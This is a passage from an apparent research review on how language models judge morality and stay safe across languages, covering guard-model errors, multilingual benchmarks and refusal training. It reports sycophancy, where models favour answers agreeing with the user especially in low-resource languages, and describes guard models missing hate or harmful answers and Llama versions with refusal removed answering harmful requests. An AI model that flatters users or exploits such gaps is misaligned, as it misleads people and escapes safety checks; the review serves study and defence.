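If Hindi speakers wrote and judged the Hindi scenarios, bad translation can't explain the models' low score in Hindi. The models also can't have scored badly just because they followed Hindi speakers' values instead of English speakers'. This is the best evidence that the English advantage isn't just a product of translated tests.

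It is unclear whether the scenarios match across languages. Farid and colleagues describe them as independent, but also count how often a model gives different verdicts on the same UniMoral scenario in two languages, which requires matched scenarios. If they don't match, the English ones may simply be easier, but if they do, some may be translations after all. Each language also has only 194 scenarios.

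The Hindi score is so low that it probably doesn't reflect moral judgement at all. Suppose that the correct answers divide equally between two options. A model that always picks the same option would get a weighted F1 of

$$0.5 \times \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} + 0.5 \times 0 \approx 0.33$$

which is almost exactly the Hindi score. Answers that the software couldn't read may also have lowered it. In an example that Farid and colleagues print, the model's Hindi response contained no usable verdict.

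The Chinese dataset provides less support for a general English advantage. Scores on it were highest in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Each item pairs a situation with either the right or the wrong action, so random answers would score about 0.5 if right and wrong actions are equally common. The order of the languages on this test therefore means very little.

Farid and colleagues also tested whether models adopt the values of each language's speakers. UniMoral records how much the human judges care about values such as loyalty and authority. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of these values significantly predicted the models' choices, and care for others was not a significant predictor in any of the six languages. With so few scenarios, the analysis could have missed moderate effects, but it offers little evidence that the models had learned local values.

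The models did have text in the local language to learn from. For OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, the researchers matched phrases in its responses to documents in that data. About 89% of the matched web pages for Chinese responses and 85% for Spanish ones were in the same language as the response. A Chinese phrase will usually match a Chinese page, so these high shares are expected. A match also doesn't show that the page influenced the verdict.

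### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

When a user writes in Chinese, a model usually both reads the case and reasons about it in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two separately. They gave nine models stories in English or Chinese and told them to write out their reasoning in English or Chinese. The models had to judge whether the narrator was in the wrong in 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas.

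The researchers measured the effect of each language by the change in *Y*, the percentage of stories in which the model condemned the narrator. For reasoning language, the effect is

$$\frac{|Y_{EN,CN}-Y_{EN,EN}| + |Y_{CN,CN}-Y_{CN,EN}|}{2}$$

where the first label gives the story's language and the second gives the language of the reasoning. Suppose a model condemns the narrator in 45% of English stories when it reasons in English and 37% when it reasons in Chinese. For the Chinese versions, the rates are 42% and 36%. The effect of reasoning language is then (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 points, while the effect of story language is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points.

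| Stories | Effect of reasoning language | Effect of story language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit conflicts | 7.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Chinese dilemmas | 6.9 points | 3.3 points |

Reasoning language had about twice the effect on the overall condemnation rate. The result was similar for the Reddit stories when the researchers used Google Translate instead of a language model. But models varied a lot. Changing the reasoning language shifted Baidu's Ernie by over 20 points and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by less than 3.

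Reasoning language doesn't dominate when one counts reversed verdicts rather than the change in the overall rate. On the Reddit stories, changing either language reversed roughly the same number of verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story language reversed clearly more verdicts in four of the nine models. The two measures can differ because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate. For example, a new reasoning language and a new story language might each reverse 20 verdicts. If the reasoning language makes 14 more lenient and 6 harsher, the net change is 8. If the story language makes 11 more lenient and 9 harsher, the net change is only 2. So reasoning language seems to push verdicts more consistently in one direction, while story language matters just as much to a user who asks about a single case.

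Models' judgements mostly shift towards leniency in Chinese. When both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, models condemned the narrator less often than when both were in English. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.1 to 10.6 points. In one case, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. A model condemned them in English but sided with them in Chinese.

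To find out whether the models' priorities had changed too, Li and colleagues had language models rate how strongly each story involved seven values, including care, loyalty and two kinds of authority. They then estimated how much each value affected a model's verdicts in each of the four combinations. The values ranked similarly across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.88. The researchers conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

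This is plausible, but the method allows for some change in priorities. With seven values, three pairs of neighbours could swap places and the rank correlation would still be

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{7 \times (7^2 - 1)} \approx 0.89$$

The write-up is also inconsistent, since its conclusion says that the reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks".

The cause of the leniency is uncertain as well. The models' reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. The instructions also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have led it to play a role. When told to reason in English about Chinese stories, some models, especially Chinese ones, often kept reasoning in Chinese. Among the models that mostly complied, reasoning language still had the larger effect, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of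 2 on the Chinese dilemmas.

The experiment covers only English and Chinese, both high-resource languages, so it can't show whether verdicts become more lenient in non-English languages in general, or whether the same pattern occurs in a language the model understands poorly.

### The human foreign-language effect

People's moral judgements can also change with the language, as Costa and colleagues described in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014). Khandelwal and colleagues summarise the research as showing that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. The usual explanation is that a foreign language provokes less emotion. Greater proficiency in the language may weaken the effect.

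Li and colleagues see a parallel with the leniency of models in Chinese, though they call the analogy imperfect. Willingness to sacrifice one person isn't the same as leniency towards someone who may have behaved badly, and nobody has shown that a model's verdicts depend on anything like a weaker emotional response. It is also unclear which language should count as native for a model. English is a natural candidate for most, but Chinese could be just as native to Ernie or Qwen. If the analogy held, Chinese models might become more lenient in English, and comparing them with other models would be a simple test.

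If models followed the human pattern, we would expect them to weigh consequences more in languages they handle badly. The only direct evidence on sacrifice-style reasoning suggests the opposite. Farid and colleagues used a language model to classify the ethical reasoning of Qwen 3.5 27B, and found that it relied most on weighing consequences in five languages but on duties and rules in Hindi. This result comes from one model, and a human expert checked only 40 of the classifications.

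### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

A model's judgement can also bend towards the user's opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. They used 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, with 150 prompts per topic in each language. The models didn't write replies. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one answer that endorsed the user's view and one that disagreed or refused, then scored how probable the model found each answer:

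$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each *p* is the probability the model assigns to one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by *N* prevents longer answers from automatically scoring lower. A prompt counts as sycophantic if the agreeing answer has the higher score. The lower tier in the table includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and the lowest includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

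| Model | High tier (19 languages) | Lower tier (14) | Lowest tier (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was most sycophantic in the lowest tier. Shah and colleagues describe this as a collapse of alignment, but a simpler reading is that the models may have lost their preference for disagreeing rather than gained one for agreeing. A model that couldn't understand the answers would choose the agreeing one about half the time, unless that answer's wording was more predictable, and most of the rates in the lowest tier are fairly close to 50%.

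The results by topic fit this reading. Mistral's rate rose by 29 points between the high and lowest tiers on both neutral and safety-critical topics, and most other models' rates also rose about equally on both. But chance can't explain everything, because some models chose the agreeing answer over 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

Sarvam-M, whose design favours Indian languages, did as well in the lower tier as in the high one, so good support for particular languages seems to help. The researchers attribute this partly to tokenizers that split words in those languages into fewer pieces. They call the evidence causal, but they didn't change any model's tokenizer, and languages whose words split into many pieces also tend to have little training text. The test also measures only which of two fixed answers a model prefers, and in ordinary use the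 model may write something different from both.

### Moral questionnaires in translation

Another approach is to give models questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) used the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well 36 statements describe them. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (the idea that rewards should match effort), loyalty, authority and purity. Four models answered official translations in eight languages, 100 times in each.

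Aksoy grouped English, French, Spanish and Russian as Western languages, and Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese as non-Western. The table shows the average score in the non-Western group minus the average in the Western one:

| Value | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral NeMo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.37 | −0.63 | −0.84 | −0.45 |
| Equality | +0.48 | +0.08 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
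| Proportionality | −0.04 | −0.92 | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| Loyalty | −0.07 | −0.57 | −0.47 | −0.69 |
| Authority | +0.22 | −0.34 | −0.27 | −0.68 |
| Purity | −0.26 | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.19 |

Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms. The scores vary, but in 21 of the 24 comparisons the ratings were lower in the non-Western languages, including on all six values for both Mistral NeMo and Llama. The models seem to differ across languages more in how they use the scale than in their values.

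One way to correct for this is to subtract each model's average difference across the six values. Authority then becomes relatively more important in the non-Western languages for Mistral NeMo (+0.18) and relatively less important for Llama (−0.23). If both models had learned the same cultural difference from text, they would probably agree on its direction.

Aksoy also compared the models' answers with human answers in six of the languages, leaving out Chinese and Farsi for lack of data. The models' answers were closest to the human ones in English and differed more in Arabic and Japanese. This too is evidence against successful cultural adaptation. The instructions may also have distorted the models' answers, because they banned words such as "cannot" and "however", and any negative sentence about the subject.

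Even among people, a statement can measure different things in different countries. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, tested candidate statements for the questionnaire in the United States and India. Americans who agreed with the statement "It is not my problem that someone else has suffered in their life" tended to score lower on an older measure of care (correlation −0.35), but in India there was almost no relationship (−0.05). The researchers used tests like these to select statements for people, but nobody has shown that the final questionnaire measures the same thing in a language model.

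### When the translation changes the question

None of the candidate statements, as Atari and colleagues print them, contains the word "immoral". Many simpler tests rely on that word, asking a model whether an act is immoral. The standard Mandarin version would use *bu daode*. Chinese speakers apply this term more readily to spitting, and less readily to killing, than English speakers apply "immoral".

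A model can appear to care much less about harm in Mandarin than in English because of the word used in the question. Suppose a researcher scores a model's concern about harm by how often it calls killing, stealing and intentionally hurting someone immoral, and the model uses "immoral" and its Mandarin translation, *bu daode*, exactly as the students surveyed by Buchtel and colleagues did. It would score 80% in English, matching the Western students, and 51% in Mandarin, matching those in Beijing. The 29-point drop would come from the choice of word, since the Beijing students who didn't choose *bu daode* could still condemn these acts in other words.

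A model could just as easily make the opposite mistake and apply the English meaning of "immoral" to *bu daode*. It would then score 80% in both languages and appear consistent while misusing an ordinary Mandarin word. Consistency across languages is therefore a poor goal for a test that depends on a moral word with no close equivalent in the other language.

### Telling the explanations apart

A few additional questions would help researchers decide why a verdict changed. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form.

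| Additional test | Weak comprehension | Cultural difference learned from text | Changed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask who did what to whom | Frequent mistakes | Correct answers | Correct answers |
| Ask about the act without the moral word | Verdicts still unreliable | Difference remains | Difference mostly disappears |
| Compare with native speakers' answers to the new question | Poor match | Good match in each language | Good match in each language |

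The second test could ask whether the act would still be wrong if everyone in another country accepted it, as the Chinese and Mongolian studies of moral attitudes did. Researchers would have to check this replacement question too, since "wrong" may not have an exact equivalent either.

Weak comprehension is the best explanation for ChatGPT's random-level score in Hindi, and probably for much of the sycophancy in Khmer and Lao. It is a less plausible explanation for the leniency in Chinese, because the models Li and colleagues tested are mostly fluent in that language. That leniency could come from learned norms, shorter reasoning or the instructions. More than one explanation can apply to the same result. For example, a model might misunderstand half of a Mongolian story and also be given a moral term that covers different acts from the English one.

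### Crossing the amount of data with vocabulary mismatch

To measure the effects of data and vocabulary separately, an experiment needs languages in which the two don't coincide. Four languages with existing studies of how people use the word for "immoral" would make a reasonable start:

| | Fairly close match to "immoral" | Substantial mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| More text | English | Mandarin |
| Less text | Lithuanian | Mongolian |

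Researchers would describe the same acts in all four languages and ask native speakers and models whether the local word for "immoral" applies. For each act, the error is the difference between the percentage of a model's answers that apply the word and the percentage of native speakers who do. If *E* is the average error in a language, the two effects are

$$\text{less text} = \frac{(E_{Lit}-E_{Eng}) + (E_{Mon}-E_{Man})}{2}$$

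$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{(E_{Man}-E_{Eng}) + (E_{Mon}-E_{Lit})}{2}$$

In an invented example, the errors are 5 points in English, 20 in Mandarin, 12 in Lithuanian and 27 in Mongolian. Having less text adds 7 points and the mismatch adds 15. More Mongolian text might remove the 7 points but leave most of the 15, unless the new text showed how Mongolians use the word. If the Mongolian error were 40 instead, each problem would make the other worse.

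The models should also answer comprehension questions and judge the same acts when the question omits the moral word. If a model's errors in Mandarin appear only when the question contains *bu daode*, vocabulary is the likely cause. If its Lithuanian errors appear in all three tasks, weak comprehension is more likely.

Farid and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Aksoy all included Chinese, but none varied the amount of data and vocabulary mismatch independently. Much of the human data is also missing. Free-listing studies exist for all four languages, but they record which acts come to mind, not how people rate them. Researchers would therefore need new ratings of a common set of acts, at least in Lithuanian and Mongolian.

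Four languages would also be too few for a firm conclusion. Mongolian differs from Lithuanian in much more than its word for "immoral", and it has far less digital text. Adding more languages to each group would help. A cleaner but more expensive method would be to train several copies of a model on different amounts of Mandarin text, much as Takase and Honda did with Japanese. The amount of data would then change while the language and its moral vocabulary stayed the same.

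## Harms that English safety categories miss

A model can handle a language well and still allow a harm that its developer never listed. Safety systems work from written lists of harm categories, and the most widely used lists come from Western policy settings. In a test of eleven languages, guard models mostly fell well short of native speakers at telling hateful messages from harmless ones, though developers now advertise guard models for as many as 119 languages.

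### From a policy to a classifier

Suppose a developer's policy forbids its model to help anyone harass people. The developer divides harassment into categories, such as threats and hate speech, and defines each one. People or language models label thousands of example messages, and the developer trains a guard model to predict the labels. The guard model estimates the probability that a new message is harmful, and the system blocks the message if that probability passes a threshold, often 0.5.

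Safety benchmarks can lose local meaning at each stage, starting with their categories. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that most import their categories with little change. An exception is IndoSafety, an Indonesian test set with seven local categories, including misinterpretation of Pancasila (the state philosophy), regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. None of the seven appears in the widely used MLCommons and Llama Guard lists.

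The labelled examples have the same problem. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, was trained on 1.91 million samples, 77% of them machine-translated from English. Any insults in those translations are ones that an English speaker thought of. Cultural adaptation can also be shallow. For example, the CultureGuard dataset replaces US Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but keeps the original categories.

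As a result, a guard model can pass a harmful local expression or block an innocent one. Yong and colleagues give examples of words that could cause each error. In South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for someone of Asian descent accused of adopting Western values. A guard model that detects only the literal meaning would let the insult through. A vulgar Chinese word can also be a compliment to someone with remarkable talent, and a guard model that flags the word as vulgar would block the compliment.

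Some filters work without safety categories, rejecting any text that a language model predicts poorly on the assumption that attacks look unusual. Mustafa and Wu report that such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

### Guard models tested in eleven languages

Both errors may have a common cause. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that existing systems judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. For example, an unknown adult and an older sibling might use the same words to ask a child not to tell their mother about a chat. The adult may be isolating the child, while the sibling may be planning a surprise.

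The researchers tested five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose items native-speaking experts wrote or validated. The 882–973 harmless items per language resemble hate speech. Some quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it, and others use profanity in a friendly way. The 138–145 hateful items contain no slurs or profanity. The guard models were PolyGuard and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and they judged all the hateful items and at least 418 harmless ones per language. These are some of the error rates for PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard:

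| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

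Both models missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They also flagged the fewest harmless items in Hindi, so a report that covered only false alarms would make it look as if the models served Hindi speakers best.

Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this. AUC measures how well the scores separate hateful items from harmless ones regardless of the threshold, and 0.5 is chance. In English it was 0.84 for Qwen3Guard and 0.87 for PolyGuard, but both models scored only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Individual native speakers scored 0.99 in English, 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. The three guard models fell reliably short of native speakers in 29 of 33 combinations of model and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native annotators labelled 55% of the harmless items hateful.

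A larger model helped only in some languages. Average AUC in nine languages rose from 0.65 with the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter version. AUC barely changed in Arabic and Hindi, where the larger version missed more of the hate.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that PolyGuard silences Arabic speakers most and protects them worse than speakers of most other languages. The evidence that it protects them poorly is good. Arabic also had the highest false-alarm rate, but the rates differed between languages by no more than chance would produce, so this is weak evidence that PolyGuard silences Arabic speakers most.

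The test also doesn't show that wording is the main cause of the errors, because poor comprehension of Arabic would produce a low AUC too. The guard models are designed to judge requests to a chatbot, and a cautious chatbot policy might deliberately flag any message that quotes hate speech. No public test sets exist for checking whether a system that judges behaviour would be better at detecting grooming or scams. All three researchers are connected with Tuteliq, which develops such systems, though they tested none of its products.

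### What a count of languages means

A list of supported languages shows where a developer intends a guard model to work, but it is poor evidence of how well the model works there. PolyGuard supports 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, the two in which it did worst. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, but Sabadin and colleagues tested only eleven, none of them low-resource.

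Developers' own tests may not fill this gap. Mustafa and Wu note that DuoGuard's developers claim it supports 29 languages but tested it in only four, all high-resource. They also cite results from RabakBench, a test set for Singapore, where Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 score (100% is perfect) of 66.5% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 0.06% in Chinese. People in Singapore use both languages, often on the same platforms.

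### Translated, adapted and native tests

The cheapest way to test more languages is to translate an existing benchmark. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, which has 28,000 items in ten languages. Professional translators produced it and proofread it twice, and the researchers removed sentences tied to Chinese culture to make the test universal. They acknowledge that the translated sentences may not represent harm in the other cultures. Removing local material makes languages easier to compare, but it limits the test to harms that the original list included.

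*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines translated, adapted and natively sourced material in a dataset of 45,000 entries in 12 languages. The adaptation process uses machine translation, rewriting by a language model and human corrections. According to Mustafa and Wu, it reduced the translation error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. However, the harm categories are still Western, and improving the wording doesn't add harms that those categories leave out.

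The Aya red-teaming dataset contains harmful prompts that people wrote directly in eight languages. According to *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), each prompt is labelled "global" if the harm is common to many societies or "local" if it is specific to one. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a model refuses global prompts but fails on local ones, which an overall score would hide. *XL-SafetyBench* itself is more specific, with 25 subcategories for each country based on local institutions, platforms and laws.

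Native speakers who write their own tests have found problems that translated tests don't cover. Models that looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often when IndoSafety's prompts were in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items of BengaliMoralBench, which cover subjects such as the etiquette of power cuts and the difference between *zakat*, an Islamic religious duty, and voluntary charity. A translator working from an English ethics test would not encounter these subjects.

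But writing prompts natively doesn't automatically make a test harder. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, built three test sets for seven South-East Asian languages, each with matching English versions. Annotators corrected translations of existing English benchmarks for the first set and wrote prompts about local topics, such as festivals and landmarks, for the second. The third concerns things people should not do in each country. The scores below measure how well two guard models separated harmful prompts from the rest, with 100 as a perfect score:

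| Test set | Qwen3Guard 8B: English | Qwen3Guard 8B: South-East Asian languages | PolyGuard-Qwen: English | PolyGuard-Qwen: South-East Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated general harms | 94.1 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 85.2 |
| Native prompts on local topics | 96.3 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 94.9 |
| Local taboos | 55.0 | 45.9 | 53.8 | 41.0 |

Both models did better on the native prompts than on the translated ones, probably because the harmful intent was usually clear. They did far worse on local taboos, even in English. On average across all the systems tested, scores fell by about 6 points when the language changed and by about 36 when the prompts moved from general harms to local taboos. This suggests that the main problem was a lack of knowledge of local norms rather than of the language.

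The researchers generated the taboo prompts from English templates and had professionals translate them, so local knowledge seems to have mattered more than the prompts' original language. LoDNA's internal measurements barely changed when native speakers localised the prompts, which is also a reason not to expect too much from rewriting alone.

The 36-point drop probably exaggerates the effect of local norms. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guessing roughly equals the share of harmful items. That share is about 50% in the first two sets but probably lower for the taboo prompts, because many had an ambiguous "sensitive" label that Tasawong and colleagues counted as safe. When the systems judged responses instead of prompts, sensitive items counted as harmful and the drop was only about 21 points.

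### A harmless question with a dangerous answer

Most safety tests contain malicious requests, but the answer to an innocent question can also harm a user. Lemofouet and colleagues describe examples collected by Inuwa-Dutse in 2025, in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe recommendations in Hausa, presenting toxic local products as safe for people.

Better refusal training wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the user hasn't asked for anything the model should refuse. The model has to know what the product is and that it is toxic. A benchmark translated from English is unlikely to include the product.

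These examples don't show how often Hausa speakers receive such advice. Asking about the same products in English would show whether the model lacks knowledge about them or has that knowledge but fails to use it correctly in Hausa.

A guard model could in principle catch the dangerous answer, but in the South-East Asian test, LlamaGuard 3 8B misclassified over 99% of the pairs in which a safe prompt received a harmful response, often labelling both parts safe. Tasawong and colleagues also found that harmful prompts made guard models more likely to flag the response, whatever it contained. A guard model that relies on the prompt to judge the response will tend to miss a harmful response to a safe prompt.

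### Polite refusals

A correct refusal can be hard for a test to recognise when it is indirect. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes' full report on their ten-language joint test, notes that French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi answers avoid direct refusals, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, models sometimes suggested a legal alternative without confronting the user, or advised against the act instead of declining to help.

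Politeness is a plausible explanation for the indirect refusals, but the evidence for it is mixed. One of the French refusals in the report opens with a plain "Je ne peux pas" ("I can't"). The Japanese institute found that 62% of outputs in one test were in English, so Japanese politeness can't explain all the indirect answers in that test. A model might also refuse indirectly because its refusal training transferred poorly.

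Whatever the reason, indirect refusals can badly distort a test. In the Japanese institute's check of an LLM judge on 400 prompts, the judge missed many refusals as well as many unacceptable answers:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, according to humans | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals, according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge recognised only 44% of the first model's refusals and 67% of the second's. If a study counted an answer as compliance whenever the judge didn't label it a refusal, it would report compliance rates of 83% and 63%, but humans found only 20% and 8% of the answers unacceptable. Even if the judge recognised every refusal, some of this discrepancy would remain, because many acceptable answers weren't refusals.

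Identifying refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", as in the Gemini test in West African languages, would probably work even less well than using the judge. It is safer to record separately whether an answer is a refusal and whether it gives harmful help, and to have native speakers describe what a refusal looks like in their language.

A mild objection to a sexist suggestion can pass a safety test and still do harm. When a user suggested denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. The Farsi answer was acceptable under the test's rules, but Canada's institute, which assessed the answers in Farsi, warned that such a response could reinforce sexism.

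### Who decides what counts as harm

Many researchers want local communities to define harm. The practical case is strong, since outsiders can't list harms they have never heard of. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Banerjee and colleagues that proposes ways for communities to define harm. Yong and colleagues suggest that linguists and anthropologists help write principles about culture-specific harms, and that researchers explore separate safety baselines for each language. Mustafa and Wu want developers to derive their categories from local communities or check the categories with them.

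The opposing worry is that local norms can include prejudice. In this literature, it comes mostly from supporters of local testing, such as the Canadian institute. The best evidence is a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which Sabadin and colleagues summarise. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. If most of a community holds such beliefs, letting its members vote on the labels could leave a minority unprotected.

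Sabadin and colleagues propose a more widely shared standard based on acts that occur in every society, such as isolating a child or demanding money. They accept that culture also affects how people judge what a message is doing. Mustafa and Wu similarly argue that differences in how people express harm do not make harm itself relative.

It seems reasonable, then, for a common list to name the prohibited acts and for local speakers to identify the expressions that perform them. This works well for "banana", because a general rule against racial insults already covers it. It also works for the Hausa case, since poisoning is harmful everywhere.

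Labelling text as safe or harmful works less well when people disagree about whether the act itself is harmful. Tasawong and colleagues required text to be culturally appropriate under a country's traditions and regulations, and their annotators disagreed more about cultural items than general ones. Some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others didn't. Thai law punishes insults to the royal family but not criticism of it. Tasawong and colleagues introduced a "sensitive" label for cases without a clear majority, but the guard models they examined usually classified these cases as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

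Local law would give developers a more definite answer. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its categories and rules from 17 regional regulatory sources. But a government's rules may not match what its people want, and some governments restrict peaceful criticism. Adding local categories to a common list therefore has risks too. A guard model could use IndoSafety's category of regional separatism to block peaceful arguments for independence as well as calls for violence.

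## Ways to carry safety training into more languages

Researchers have tried to strengthen weak refusals outside English by adding training data, changing the training objective and editing the model's weights directly. In small open models, the best of these methods can cut unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali by more than half. The gains tend to be smaller in languages the model handles poorly. Most methods use the model's English behaviour as the standard.

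### The limit set by pre-training

The obvious remedy is to translate English safety data and train on it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried this on Llama 2 7B, starting from the version without any safety training. They used machine translation to produce data in nine languages besides English, five of them low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). One model learned to imitate the translated answers, and another then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers also tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own safety-trained version. These are the shares of relevant answers that were harmful:

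| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After imitating translated answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Reinforcement learning made things worse, probably because the reward model was inaccurate. It picked the better answer 63% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance, even though it had trained on comparisons in those languages.

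The improvement in low-resource languages may be even smaller than the table suggests, because the harmful rates leave out irrelevant answers. Only 24.8% of the answers in these languages were relevant before training and 28.2% after imitation. Multiplying these figures by the harmful rates shows that about 20% of all prompts received a harmful answer both before and after.

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pre-training. The model started out almost equally unsafe in high- and low-resource languages, and a gap appeared only after safety training, even with equal amounts of data in each language. The model may have known too little Hausa or Kamba to learn from the examples. But machine translation is also worse in these languages, which could also explain the gap. A more direct test used ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pre-training on multilingual text. After imitation training,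 ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low- and high-resource languages, which only weakly supports the pre-training explanation.

Later results give more support to safety training in English alone, but how well it works depends on the model. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) trained two newer models on just 2,000 English safety examples. By one judge's labels, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe rate in Swahili fell from 55.9% to 33.4%, while Qwen 3 8B's rose from 72.9% to 75.8%. Before this training, Llama solved 58% of a set of mathematics problems in Swahili and Qwen solved 43%, although Qwen did far better than Llama in Korean. English safety training can therefore help considerably in Swahili, but apparently only if the model already handles Swahili reasonably well.

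### Which languages to train on

Krasnodębska and colleagues also used RefusEU, the dataset behind the earlier comparison of two Llama sizes, for a controlled test of training data. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so the models answered most harmful requests. They then used direct preference optimisation to teach the models to refuse again, with preference pairs in different sets of the 12 European languages. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer in six high-resource languages and six lower-resource ones.

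| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high | 8B, lower | 70B, high | 70B, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on all 12 languages worked best only for the larger model, although Krasnodębska and colleagues write that it worked best at both sizes. It gave the smaller model the worst overall average. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data, because the full set has 12 times as many pairs as the English one. The larger model might also have done better with 34,668 English pairs.

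After English-only training, the smaller model often stopped answering in the user's language. Only 23% of its answers to Slovak prompts and 41% of its answers to Czech prompts were in the right language. It may have refused so reliably partly because it switched to English, where refusal is easiest. Refusing in English is safe, but a Slovak speaker may not understand the refusal.

Training on English sometimes worked better than training on the target language. The 8B model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of Latvian prompts after training on Latvian and 6.2% after training on English. For Czech prompts, training on Czech worked better (1.2% against 2.4%). Latvian training also transferred poorly to English, where 35% of answers were still harmful. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1 point in nearly every case, but the smaller model's writing became less fluent and less correct,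 especially in the lower-resource languages.

These models had learned to refuse before other developers removed the ability, so restoring it may be easier than teaching it for the first time. The results are good evidence about which data help with European languages, but weaker for Hausa or Kamba.

### Translated, template-made and local examples

Translating safety data is harder than translating ordinary text, because a well-behaved language model may refuse to translate a harmful request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid this problem with templates. A language model first replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance. It then translates the harmless remainder and fills the blanks directly in the target language. Filling them with harmless words instead gives a matching prompt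 that a model should answer. For some prompts, the blanks are filled with local organisations, events or institutions from a "cultural card", which one language model writes for each language and another checks.

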